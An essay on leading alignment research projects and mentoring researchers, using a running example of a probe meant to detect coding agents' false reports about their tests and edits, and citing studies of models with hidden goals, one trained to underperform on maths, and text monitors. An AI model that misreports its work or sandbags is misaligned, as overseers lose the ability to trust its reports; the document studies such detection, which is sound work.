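Compute is often fixed before the team writes the scope. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), for example, came out of AI Safety Camp, which provided the compute for the experiments. A team with little compute can do most of its work on a small model and repeat only the main analysis on a large one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues did this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), using models with 9 billion and 70 billion parameters.

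### What to do first

The project needs both a good dataset and a signal that a probe can find. The lead estimates that the dataset will take two weeks and has a 90% chance of success. The signal check will take one week and has a 40% chance. It is tempting to start with the dataset, which is the safer job and seems to come first. But if the team stops at the first failure, the expected times are:

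Dataset first: 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 weeks

Signal check first: 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 weeks

The team always pays for the first part, and pays for the second only if the first succeeds. To get a general rule, call the two parts A and B, with durations *t* and probabilities of failure *q*. Starting with A takes *t*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>A</sub>)*t*<sub>B</sub> on average, and starting with B takes *t*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>)*t*<sub>A</sub>. The first is smaller when

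*q*<sub>A</sub> / *t*<sub>A</sub> > *q*<sub>B</sub> / *t*<sub>B</sub>

So the team should start with the part that has the highest probability of failure per week. The signal check scores 0.6 and the dataset 0.05. Even a dataset that was certain to fail would score only 0.5, so the check would still come first.

The rule also works for more than two parts. Swapping two neighbouring parts doesn't affect the parts before them, or the chance of reaching the parts after them. So the same comparison gives the best order for every neighbouring pair, and the best plan is to do the parts from the highest ratio to the lowest.

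The idea comes from Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), which MAIA, an alignment group at MIT, includes in its course readings. If a failure can come to light at any point during a part, Steinhardt replaces *q* with −ln(1 − *q*), which mostly matters for parts that are very likely to fail. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) summarises the essay's strategy as "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate" and applies it to individual experiments. He starts by sending 10 to 100 messages to a model in a chat window, then adds examples to the prompt. He trains a model only if simpler methods haven't settled the question, and generally uses reinforcement learning last.

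### When the rule misleads

The rule assumes the parts are independent, but here they aren't quite. If the team has labelled its 200 reports badly, the probe might find a strong signal for the wrong thing. The lead can deal with this by doing a little of the dataset work first. On the first morning, two people separately label the same 40 reports and compare their answers.

It also assumes that the team does one thing at a time. If one contributor builds the dataset while another checks for a signal, the expected time falls from 1.8 weeks to 1.4, because 60% of the time both stop after a week and otherwise they finish in two. But the expected work rises from 1.8 person-weeks to 2.4. The extra work is worth it if a deadline is close or the second contributor has nothing better to do.

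Sometimes part of a project is useful even if the project fails. If probes don't work, a good set of false reports would still help the company test its text monitors, which is a reason to build the set.

The most serious problem is that a quick check can fail when the idea is sound. A commenter on Perez's post argued that this makes Steinhardt's approach harder to apply to deep learning, where one failed attempt reveals little about the general idea. The commenter recommended quickly trying many distinct approaches instead. Work on probes supports the claim about failed attempts. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became fragile when conditions changed. After training on more varied writing styles, the probes scored about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen, so a team that stopped at the first failure would have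 abandoned a method that worked.

One safeguard is to measure the best result to expect under easy conditions. A standard probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested scored 0.374 on one dataset, which is worse than guessing. But when they trained and tested probes on the same kind of data, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. So the activations usually contained a usable signal, even where the standard probe missed it. For the signal check, the lead should therefore train the probe on some of the hand-checked reports and test it on the rest. If that probe fails too, the team has a much better reason to stop.

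### Exploring, understanding and distilling

According to 80,000 Hours, Nanda had mentored about 50 people by 2025. He divides the work that comes after choosing a problem into three stages: exploration, understanding and distillation.

In the **exploration** stage, the team tries to learn as much as possible about the problem, often without a hypothesis. The contributors read false reports, plot the probe's scores and try odd cases. The lead decides which surprises to follow and when the team knows enough to test something specific. Junior researchers often get stuck here because they think they should already have a hypothesis and a clear next step. The lead can help by telling them which stage they are in and giving them a list of quick checks. The opposite mistake is to accept the first plausible explanation and stop looking.

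Some evidence from outside AI suggests that exploration is worthwhile. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of structural-biology labs, simulated the labs without exploration and found that they would have produced substantially less work and received fewer citations. But those labs were choosing among many projects with a clear measure of success, so the result may be of little use in deciding how long one team should explore one problem.

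In the **understanding** stage, the team tests specific hypotheses. If the probe gives high scores to false reports, it may be detecting that the agent knows the claim is false, or only that the agent's tests went badly, which is when most false reports occur. The team can separate these explanations by running the probe on honest reports of failed tests. If it flags "two tests failed" as often as it flags a lie, it is detecting failed tests. The lead decides which rival explanations are worth an experiment. The typical mistake is too little scepticism. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless for this reason, and says he often dismisses a paper because it never tested a simple, boring explanation.

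**Distillation** means reducing the findings to a few claims and giving enough evidence to persuade a sceptical reader. The lead decides which claims the evidence can support and which experiments are still missing. People often leave this too late because they see writing as time taken from research. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for a paper, because teams usually discover while writing that they need more experiments. The lead's plan leaves four weeks. Thinking about the paper too early can also be a problem, because it leads people to choose questions that will appeal to reviewers. Teams often have to go back a stage. For example, if the probe misclassifies the honest reports of failed tests in week nine, the team is no longer ready to write.

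### Dividing the work and deciding each week

Before dividing the work, the lead should find out which parts of the method matter most. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompt, training facts, model layer and choice of words to read. The prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and no other factor explained more than 3%, so the team fixed the others and concentrated on prompts. This was a sensible way to decide, although the percentages depend on the options tried, and the team tried 57 pairs of prompts but only three layers.

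Each contributor should be responsible for a question, such as "How often does a text monitor catch these reports?", and not just a task. The person working on baselines should try to beat the probe. In tests on models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with a simple baseline, which asked the model whether it had been truthful and measured how strongly it leaned towards each answer. The median scores were almost identical, at 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the baseline. Without that comparison, a team could easily have overestimated the probe.

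The lead should also include the strongest monitors the company could realistically use. The text monitors in *Telling FIBS* didn't have access to the agent's reasoning, and a monitor with access to it might be better at detecting false reports. Some commercial models performed worse because their providers blocked many of the requests.

The contributors agree on a file format and practise on the first 200 reports until the real dataset is ready, so that they can all start work at the same time. One of them keeps the final test set away from the others. Perez asks collaborators for a short daily update on what they did, what they will do next and what is blocking them. He also asks them to bring a ranked list of next steps to each weekly meeting, because a supervisor can rank options more easily than invent them.

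Suppose in week five the probe catches 70% of false claims about tests but only 20% of false claims about which files the agent changed. The contributors propose collecting more examples of the second kind, which would take a week, or moving to a larger model, which would take two. The lead asks someone to spend a day reading the reports the probe missed. If the agent had lost track of which files it changed, it didn't know its claims were false, and neither proposal would help. She writes down the decision, who is responsible for it and when they will report back.

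### Checking results the lead did not produce

The lead is responsible for numbers she hasn't calculated, and she can't redo all the work, but a few checks catch many errors. She can read 20 randomly chosen reports from each class, with the probe's score beside each one, and ask another contributor to reproduce the main result from the raw files. The team can also shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If its score on the test set doesn't fall to about 0.5, information about the answers is leaking into the test.

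She should also ask how the labels were checked. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated that 0.74% of the labels in their training data were wrong, treating another AI model's judgements as correct. The lead's test set needs a lower error rate, because if 0.74% of its "honest" reports were really false, correctly flagging them could account for most of the false alarms that the 1% limit allows.

A correct number can also mislead if nobody explains how it was chosen. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average score across their datasets from 0.689 to 0.721 with a single probe picked in advance, and to 0.797 by picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. They describe the second figure as a ceiling. A contributor who showed only that figure at a meeting would make the lead too optimistic, because the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. The lead should therefore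 ask how many versions the team tried before it got the result on the slide.

### Agreeing on credit

Authorship is easiest to agree on in the first week, before anyone knows which part of the work will matter most. The lead should write down who is likely to be first author and what would change that. People who do comparable amounts of work can share first authorship. Natarajan and colleagues listed three equal first authors, and Hollinsworth and colleagues listed two.

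Author order shows little about who did what. *Telling FIBS* thanks one person for project management and five for managing the computing resources. It also describes how the team used AI tools to write software, generate data and draft text, while the authors took responsibility for the result. A short statement of who proposed the question, built the dataset and designed the main experiments would help a junior researcher even more, because she may later have to show an employer which decisions were hers.

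### Changing course or stopping

Stopping conditions work only if the lead sets them before the results arrive. By week six, people have put a lot into the project and can usually think of one more thing to try. A good condition includes a date, a measurement and a threshold, so two people looking at the same result would agree on whether the project has met it.

Failing a condition doesn't always end the project. Suppose that after week three the two labellers disagree on 15% of reports, mostly about vague claims such as "the code is well tested". The lead can restrict the project to claims about specific tests and give the team three more days. This changes the question, so she rewrites the scope and tells everyone who is relying on the result. If the labellers still disagree, she should stop the project, because repeated extensions would make the condition meaningless.

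The week-six condition is harder to apply. Suppose the text monitor costs no more than the probe and catches just as many false reports. Someone will say that the probe might do better on a larger model. That could be a good reason for a new project, which the lead would weigh against her other ideas, but this project has already given her the comparison she wanted. The team spends two weeks writing it up, and the company keeps its text monitor.

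### How projects go wrong

Projects often grow without anyone deciding to expand them. One early sign is that the team adds an experiment without dropping another or extending the deadline. A second is that contributors give different answers when the lead asks each of them to write the research question in one sentence. To limit this growth, the lead can keep a list of ideas for later projects and add work to the current one only if the team drops something that would take as long.

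In other projects, nobody makes decisions. The same item appears on the agenda two weeks in a row, or the contributors run every version of an experiment because no one has chosen between them. This is more likely when a project has several senior advisers. The remedy is to assign each open decision to one person, with a deadline. If that person can't choose by then, the team runs the option that needs the fewest resources.

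A lead who used to be a strong contributor may start taking coding tasks back from her team, usually with good intentions and close to a deadline. Many leads write code, which is fine, but it is a warning sign if other people are waiting for hers. If a contributor is stuck, the lead can work beside him for an hour and leave the task with him. If she has already taken it over, she should hand it back with a clear description of the remaining work.

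The most damaging failure is a hidden negative result. Contributors rarely lie about one, but they may show only the best run, say for a second week that they are "still debugging", or drop from the slides a baseline that was beating the probe. The lead can have the team record every run in a shared table before anyone interprets it, and can ask about failures first at meetings. Her reaction to the first bad result will probably matter more than either rule. Perez tells collaborators that every experiment is a win if they learn from it, but a team will believe this only if its lead acts as though it were true.

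Reporting a bad result can also lead to a better explanation of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on eight models with hidden goals. It did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, scoring 63%. They reported this and investigated why. When they showed the model an example of the hidden behaviour, the score rose to 93%, which suggests that without the example the model may not have believed it had the goal. Explanations found after a failure deserve some suspicion, because a team can nearly always think of one. But this one led to a prediction the team could test, and readers can judge it because the paper includes the 63%.

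## Mentoring and supervising researchers

On the probe project, the lead suggested that someone read the false reports the probe had missed. The suggestion took about a minute to make and could save the contributors a week or two of useless work. Much of what a supervisor adds is quick advice of this kind, based on judgement that takes years to acquire.

In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, his 2025 notes for applicants, Nanda describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste while they develop their own. He helps them choose a problem, design an experiment that could settle a question, and find papers and techniques they have missed. Some fellows also like having someone to hold them accountable and tell them when the work is going well. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, he adds that a mentor can press people to abandon a direction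 that isn't working. When he started supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made.

A rough calculation suggests that mentoring meetings might be worth the time they take. A 90-minute meeting between a mentor and two fellows uses 4.5 hours of people's time. If one meeting in ten stops both fellows from wasting a week, it saves 80 hours, or 8 hours per meeting on average. The meetings would still break even if an hour of the mentor's time were worth three of a fellow's. One in ten is a guess, but it doesn't seem high for people new to research.

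### Nanda's system

Nanda described his mentoring system to 80,000 Hours in 2025. He takes on eight fellows about every six months and puts them in pairs. Each pair works on one project and meets him for 90 minutes a week. Four pairs take 6 hours a week, which he says he can fit into one evening. But he finds it hard to get people to move on, and at the time he had about sixteen fellows. If they all kept their pairs and weekly meetings, he would spend 12 hours a week on them, on top of running a team at Google DeepMind.

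Over the long run, the number of fellows a mentor has at once equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay on average. If eight arrive every six months, a stay of six months gives eight fellows and a stay of twelve months gives sixteen. The main programme lasts 12 weeks, but fellows often extend it by 3 to 12 months to finish a paper or write a second. A mentor who wanted fellows to stay for a year and still have only 6 hours of meetings a week would have to accept four every six months instead of eight. Those 6 hours would not include messages between meetings, comments on drafts or selecting fellows.

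The system depends on that selection. Applicants first spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and send Nanda a write-up. About 32 enter a five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. He then chooses about eight, mainly based on how the sprint went. He kept the five-week phase for the following round, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). By the time he commits to weekly meetings, he has seen each person do research with little supervision.

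He looks for independence more than experience. In one cohort, five of his eight fellows had done little interpretability research before. He says all his recent fellows have published a paper at a leading machine-learning conference as joint first authors. This is good evidence that the system works for the people he selects, but many of them might have done well with another mentor or with none. If a new contributor needs help every day, a lead can't expect 90 minutes a week to be enough.

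The system's largest omission is the code. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read it and just hopes it isn't full of bugs. Working in pairs helps, because each fellow can check the other's work. A lead who is responsible for the numbers needs stronger assurance, but she doesn't have to read the code herself. Before a result goes into a paper, she can have the other member of the pair reproduce it, as on the probe project.

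### A supervision meeting, step by step

Suppose two fellows are testing whether the probe for false reports also works on a second coding agent. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 on the first agent but is only 0.70 on the second. The day before their 90-minute meeting with the lead, they send her a page with the result, some example reports, a ranked list of next steps and the decisions they need from her. She could divide the meeting as follows.

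1. **Agree on the decisions (5 minutes).** The main one is what to do about the drop. Questions that a written message could answer can wait.
2. **Hear the fellows' interpretation (15 minutes).** They think the second agent represents false claims differently, so the probe needs retraining. The lead holds back her own view until they have finished. Otherwise they may simply adopt it, and she won't find out how they reason.
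3. **Look for duller explanations (30 minutes).** They read some of the reports together, and the lead notices that the second agent writes reports five times as long. The probe averages its score over every word, so one false sentence counts for much less in a long report.
4. **Choose the next experiment (20 minutes).** The fellows had ranked retraining first, which would take three days. The lead asks for the quickest test that would separate the two explanations. One fellow suggests scoring only the sentences that make claims about tests, which would take an afternoon. Everyone writes down a prediction.
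5. **Reconsider the project (10 minutes).** They ask whether the question still matters and whether the deadline is realistic. This is easy to skip when there are new results to discuss, but fellows who have spent two months on a project may not raise it themselves.
6. **Restate the decisions (10 minutes).** A fellow explains what they will do and why, and the lead corrects anything he has misunderstood. They record who will do each task and by when.

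The lead could have proposed the afternoon's test herself and saved ten minutes. She asked the fellows to propose it instead, which gave them practice at the skill they most need to learn. If she had only half an hour, she could read the interpretation in advance and spend the meeting on the third and fourth steps.

### Handing over decisions

A junior researcher won't become independent if the lead keeps making the same decisions for him. The lead can hand them over in three stages. At first she decides and explains her reasons. Then the junior researcher proposes a choice, with reasons, and she accepts or changes it. Finally, he decides and tells her afterwards.

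One person can be at different stages for different decisions. To see which ones to hand over first, suppose the junior would choose wrongly with probability *p*<sub>J</sub> and the lead with probability *p*<sub>L</sub>. A wrong choice wastes *c* working days, and waiting for the lead delays the work by *w* days. The junior should decide alone if

(*p*<sub>J</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>) × *c* < *w*

If a junior researcher and their lead meet once a week, a question that comes up at a random time waits 2.5 working days on average. Suppose the junior picks the wrong experiment 50% of the time and the lead 30% of the time, and a wrong experiment wastes two days. Asking the lead saves an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 days, which is much less than the wait, so the junior should choose without asking. A badly chosen three-month project wastes about 60 working days, so the same difference in error rates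 makes asking worth 12 days, and the junior should wait for the meeting. By this calculation, the junior should choose projects alone only if their error rate is within about four percentage points of the lead's.

The formula overstates how much he loses by waiting, because he can usually send a message or work on something else. It also leaves out what he learns from making the decision himself, which is a reason to hand decisions over slightly early. Here is a plausible timetable.

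| Decision | First month | Third month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next experiment | Junior proposes | Junior decides and reports | Junior decides and reports |
| Dropping a hypothesis | Lead decides | Junior proposes | Junior decides and reports |
| Next project | Lead decides | Junior proposes | Junior proposes, or decides if his record is good |

To judge whether a researcher is ready for the next stage, the lead can write down her own choice before she hears his. If they keep agreeing, she adds little by deciding. Their agreement doesn't prove that he is right, though, since he may only have learned to predict her. When they disagree and the experiment takes little time or compute, she can let him run his version and see what happens.

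Before the last stage, they should agree on which decisions he still has to bring to her, such as anything that would take more than a week or change what another team receives. If she later overrules him on something outside that list because she would have done it differently, he will reasonably go back to asking permission.

MATS plans for a similar progression. According to MATS's *Winter 2026*, fellows develop their research directions with their mentors and become more independent during the programme. MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer cohort that about 75% of fellows then continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months, by which point it expects them to work with high autonomy. The extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend at MATS, so much of the handover from mentor to fellow probably happens then.

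### How MATS divides the work

At MATS, the mentor supervises the research and a research manager supports the researcher. By default, a mentor and a fellow meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only research, according to *What I like about MATS and Research Management*. Nanda's longer meetings are therefore his own choice. In the Anthropic group described in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors often supervise projects together, and fellows can choose among proposed projects or pitch their own, so they depend less on one person's taste.

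*About my Job*, an account by someone who managed research at MATS's London office in 2025, describes the research manager's role alongside the mentor. The manager met each fellow for about 30 minutes a week and spent roughly another hour on follow-up, though this varied a lot. They discussed progress and well-being, set goals for the week, and worked out what the fellow needed to ask the mentor. Between meetings, the manager commented on drafts, helped with job and grant applications, and sorted out practical problems such as access to compute. Mentors could get a summary of progress, with anything sensitive removed.

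Each research manager has about six fellows and gives them a total of 9 hours of direct support a week. The manager spends about three times as long on each fellow as a mentor on the default schedule does, and uses that time for things the mentor would otherwise have to handle or, more likely, would neglect. Some research managers also review code, which would fill the main gap in Nanda's system.

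A manager can help with research without understanding it in depth. The London manager found that asking fellows about their priorities, collaborators and doubts was often useful. The danger was being too deferential. Encouraging a fellow without criticizing enough early in a project could leave them running experiments that would show nothing, so the manager made an effort to push back.

The division works best if everyone knows who makes the final decision about the research. Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety*, a job advertisement from another fellowship, says that mentors and fellows, not the research manager, set research directions. Without such a rule, a fellow could get conflicting instructions from two people and not know whose to follow.

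Fellows estimate that research management lets them get 18% more done, according to Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS. For a manager with six fellows, that adds up to 108%, or roughly the output of one more fellow. Filan thinks it plausible but not obvious that the figure can be taken at face value. People find it hard to judge how much they would have done without help, and those who like their manager may give generous estimates. One former fellow put the benefit at more than 100%. If the true average were 5%, six fellows together would gain less than a third of one person's work, and the case for the role would depend on how much of mentors' time it saves. The organisations MATS interviewed in late 2025 reported that mentors' time is scarce.

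### What studies of mentoring in science found

Large studies of academic science link good mentors with successful students, but they can't show how much of the success the mentors caused. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) used more than a million papers and records of who trained whom for nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Protégés whose mentors would later win prizes were two to four times as likely as similar protégés of other mentors to win a prize themselves, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become highly cited.

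The mentors hadn't yet won their prizes, so the prizes can't have attracted the students. But a strong student can often recognise a strong scientist early, and the scientist can choose among the students who apply. Matching protégés on recorded characteristics doesn't remove this selection effect, because databases don't record how promising someone seemed at an interview.

Ma and colleagues also found that mentees had the most impact when they moved away from their mentor's topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that mentees have to take a mentor's unwritten knowledge and do something new with it. This fits the case for letting mentees make more decisions, including the choice of topic. But the best researchers may also be the most likely to start their own line of work, whatever their mentor does.

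In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (2010), Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by how many students each person later trained. This is narrow, but it correlated with publications and membership of the National Academy. To see what would happen if mentors made no difference, they generated random networks in which each mathematician kept the same graduation date and number of students but had a different mentor.

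Students of mentors who trained fewer than three people went on to train 37% more students than expected from those networks. Among students of mentors who trained at least ten people, those from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more students than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

The change over a career appears within the same group of prolific mentors, so it can't simply be because they are better scientists than others. They may have given each student less time as they grew busier. But Malmgren and colleagues point out that these mentors might also attract ambitious students early in their careers and less ambitious ones later.

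*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) is the study most relevant to a lead deciding how many people to supervise. It covered 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics, and compared mentees from the largest quarter of groups with those from the smallest quarter. Group size was the number of people the same mentor trained within five years of the mentee's graduation. Among people who graduated in the 1990s, those from big groups were 30–40% less likely to "survive" in academia, which meant training at least one person of their own within 25 years. The figure was 38–48% in the version that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*. Survivors from big groups had more citations and usually more students than survivors from small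 groups.

Earlier studies that followed only successful academics would have detected the second result but not the first. Xing and colleagues suggest that students in big groups compete for the mentor's attention. Big groups probably attract abler students, which should have raised the survival rate in those groups, so selection on ability can't easily explain the drop. Differences in career plans could explain it, because a chemist who leaves a famous lab for a good job in industry counts as a dropout, as would many MATS fellows who join frontier labs.

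*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) followed 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedicine, and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than graduate mentors did, so it may be a mistake to give all the attention to beginners. A review quoted in *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* linked mentoring to many good outcomes, but each effect was small. Small effects are a more believable estimate of what ordinary mentoring achieves than a doubling or quadrupling, which comes from comparing the students of future prizewinners with everyone else's.

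None of these studies assigned students to mentors at random, and they mostly concern relationships that lasted years. They provide some reason to limit group size and encourage independence, but they don't show whether 90 minutes of mentoring a week is better than 30.

### Signs of bad supervision

A mentor with too many mentees may be the last to notice, because every meeting still seems useful to her. A mentee notices that she has forgotten what they decided last week, gives generic advice, or sends comments on a draft after he needed them. A biology study summarised in preLights' *Mentoring practices predictive of doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort* found that students in large labs tended to meet their mentors less often, although so did students in very small ones. If she can't reduce the number of mentees, short meetings she keeps are better than long ones she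 cancels. A Nature editorial (2025) argued that even brief, regular check-ins save time by catching problems while they are small.

**Micromanagement** often looks like generosity to the mentor, because she is giving the project so much attention. The junior researcher starts asking permission to make a plot, or stops proposing experiments because she always replaces them with her own. Frequent contact can be useful, as when a three-line daily update gets him unstuck, but if she has to approve a daily plan, he is still at the first stage of the handover. *Exaptation* (2024), a study of how mentees become independent, warns that close collaboration can turn into dependency. If the mentor can't remember when she last accepted a choice she would have made differently, she is probably controlling too much.

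Some mentors use **juniors as labour**. The junior labels data or fixes code for months, nobody tells him what question the work is meant to answer, and the results go into other people's papers. Every project involves routine work, so the warning sign is that it never leads to anything more. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had heard of PhD supervisors who delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them, which he called awful. Other supervisors don't let students take a project with them when they leave, which *Exaptation* says can hold back a young scientist. A mentor and a fellow can agree in writing at the start which question belongs to the fellow and what he may continue afterwards.

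**Advice that suits only the mentor** is the hardest failure to spot, because it is sincere and it worked for her. A researcher who once lost a year to a bad idea may tell everyone to change direction quickly, including a fellow who has dropped three good projects too soon. Her mentees may notice that she gives the same advice to people with opposite problems, or that she can explain it only by describing her own career. Nanda thinks people also tend to seek out advice that encourages what they already overdo. He tries to describe the mistakes on both sides, so that listeners can work out which one they are making. Junior researchers can ask what problem the advice is meant to solve, and check with a second mentor whether they have that problem.

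It is easier to avoid a bad supervisor than to change one. Nanda says the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are busy and because being good at research doesn't make someone patient or interested in helping others develop. Before joining a supervisor, he recommends privately asking her current students how much time she gives them, what they get from working with her and what they would change. He advises going elsewhere if they speak badly of her, even if she has a great reputation.

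## Managing people or staying a senior individual contributor

Excellent researchers can be poor supervisors, so an organisation that promotes its researchers only into management will lose some good research and end up with some bad managers. Many technical employers try to avoid this with a dual ladder, which lets technical staff rise in pay and rank without managing anyone. In alignment, senior people mostly work as people managers, technical leads without reports, or individual contributors with their own research agendas, though jobs often mix these roles.

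### Three senior positions

A people manager spends most of her week on other people's work. Anthropic asks the research managers on its interpretability team to plan projects with a research lead, coach staff, manage their performance, recruit, and explain the team's results to the rest of the company. A manager with eight reports might spend 4 hours a week in half-hour meetings with each of them, 8 hours on follow-up (an hour each), and 10 hours on hiring. That leaves 18 hours of a 40-hour week for planning, working with other teams, and reading results, mostly in pieces too short for an experiment.

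A manager has authority over hiring, workload and performance reviews, but she shares decisions about research direction. Her employer judges her on how quickly and how well the team works, whom she hires, and whether they improve. She gives up most of her own research, and with it much of the public credit. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative warns applicants for a version of this job in its fellowship that they won't find it satisfying if they mainly want to build their own publication record.

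A technical lead without direct reports still does research, but other people's plans depend on hers. In a typical week she might spend two days on an exploratory experiment and the rest reviewing proposals and talking to neighbouring teams. OpenAI expects its technical lead for safety research to make sure different teams' technical approaches work together, and wants someone who has already led large research efforts. Her employer judges her on whether the new research direction works and whether its methods get into real models.

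She has authority over the research direction but not the staff. If she thinks a contributor should drop a project, she has to persuade him or his manager. That makes it harder for her to impose a bad idea. But if the manager moves two people to something more urgent, her plan may fail, and she still has to answer for it. She also loses the long stretches of uninterrupted work that a contributor has.

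A senior individual contributor with her own agenda spends most of the week on experiments, analysis and writing, and perhaps a few hours commenting on colleagues' drafts. She controls her own time and methods, and influences other people only as far as they respect her judgement. Her employer judges her on her own results and on whether anyone uses them. But an agenda that would take four people a year would take her four years alone, unless others choose to join. She also has little say over hiring or the budget.

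### What job titles reveal

In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) described the jobs on Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team as "member of technical staff", although some people in them would be more like research engineers and others more like research scientists. A year earlier, the company had advertised the two roles separately. It still used one of the old titles a month after the 2026 post, in the job listing *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

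An outsider can tell from the title "member of technical staff" that someone does technical work, but not how senior she is, whether she chooses her own problems, or whether anyone reports to her. The title is useful inside a team because an engineer with a good research idea doesn't need a new title to pursue it. But a junior researcher who wants to become a lead can't tell from it which colleagues already are, so she has to ask who made the last few decisions about direction.

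Other frontier labs also blur the line between engineer and scientist. Anthropic combines both roles in the title of one individual contributor posting, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. In its 2024 posting for an interpretability manager, Anthropic said it had no boundary between engineering and research and expected all technical staff to contribute to both. According to the same posting, pay depends partly on a person's place on the company's "internal performance ladders". So Anthropic ranks its staff, but outsiders can't tell someone's rank from their title.

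The UK's AI Security Institute advertised for research scientists at junior, senior, staff and principal levels to work on how people might lose control of AI. "Staff" and "principal" are common names for technical ranks above senior. The institute added that it might offer a promising candidate with management experience the job of running the whole workstream, so two people who answered the same advertisement could end up on different tracks.

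The AI Security Institute's *Sub Team Lead* posting, for a team that stress-tests safeguards against misaligned models, combines the two tracks. One person sets the research agenda, manages the research scientists and deals with frontier labs and officials. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* posting separates the tracks the most. The program manager runs two to four projects at a time, writes the plans, pushes for decisions and schedules the meetings, but doesn't set the research direction.

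The table includes pay only where employers publish it themselves.

| Employer and job | Sets research direction? | Manages staff? | Published annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, member of technical staff | Varies | Title doesn't show | None in the post |
| Anthropic, research manager, interpretability | With a research lead | Yes | $340,000–425,000 |
| OpenAI, technical lead, safety research | Yes | Not stated | $460,000–555,000 |
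| OpenAI, researcher, alignment science | Designs own experiments | Not stated | $250,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, research program manager | No | Not stated | $162,000–240,000 |
| AI Security Institute, sub-team lead | Yes | Yes | £105,000–145,000 |
| AI Security Institute, research scientist, Model Transparency | Partly | Not stated | £85,000–95,000 for most recruits |
| MATS, research manager | No | No, supports fellows | $130,000–180,000 in Berkeley |
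| MATS, senior research manager | No | Yes, 3–4 research managers at first | $160,000–200,000 in Berkeley |

OpenAI pays technical leads, who set direction, much more than program managers, who coordinate. The top of the program manager's salary range is about half the bottom of the technical lead's. The technical lead's range also starts above the top of the researcher's, even though the lead's posting mentions no direct reports, which suggests that people at OpenAI can earn more without becoming managers. Anthropic's figures are less useful here because it doesn't publish a salary for the research lead who works beside the manager.

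The AI Security Institute puts researchers and managers on one pay scale with a maximum of £145,000. Each salary includes a technical allowance, which makes up slightly more than half of the total at the top level, whether or not the person manages anyone. A principal scientist could therefore in theory earn as much as a sub-team lead. The number of scientists who reach that level isn't in the job postings, and if none do, the technical track isn't much of an alternative to management.

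### Does a research manager need to be a great researcher?

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours published *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, a short article based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS. It claims that people often don't need to be great researchers to be great research managers, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can do the job very well if they have some familiarity with AI safety research. Kidd has seen many research managers at work, but MATS also needs to recruit them, so he has a reason to encourage applicants.

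MATS's hiring is consistent with the claim. Its posting for research managers asks for two to five years' experience in any combination of six areas, including project management, people management and mentoring. Technical research is only one of the six, so someone could qualify without having done any. A MATS research manager can do the job without that background because every fellow also has a mentor to judge the science. Some research managers also support too many projects for anyone to be an expert on them all. At GovAI, which runs fellowships in AI governance, the Research Manager (UK Fellowships) meets 10–15 fellows every week.

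The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative asks more of its research managers. It wants them to have done substantial analytical work themselves, in academia, policy or consulting for example, so that they can tell a solid research plan from a vague one. It also expects them to give useful feedback on topics outside their expertise. This seems a reasonable minimum, because a former consultant who has never trained a probe can still ask a fellow what result would change their mind and notice when the answer is evasive.

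Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed in 2024 reached a similar conclusion while hiring. They wanted an Amplifier with strong research vision, but the candidates with vision seemed worse at compromise. yams and colleagues report that these organisations then prioritised collaborative skills, because the job required them and existing leaders could supply the vision, and settled for some familiarity with AI safety. The organisations also worried that candidates with strong opinions about strategy would cooperate less readily with the current leaders, which is a sensible concern if those leaders are right about strategy.

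Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, argues instead that organisations of experts do better under leaders who excel at the organisation's core work. In her research, universities led by more highly cited scholars tended to perform better in later years. The link may not be entirely causal, because an improving university can more easily attract a distinguished scholar. But her argument is plausible, because a leader who has done excellent research is more likely to recognise it in others and to know what conditions it needs.

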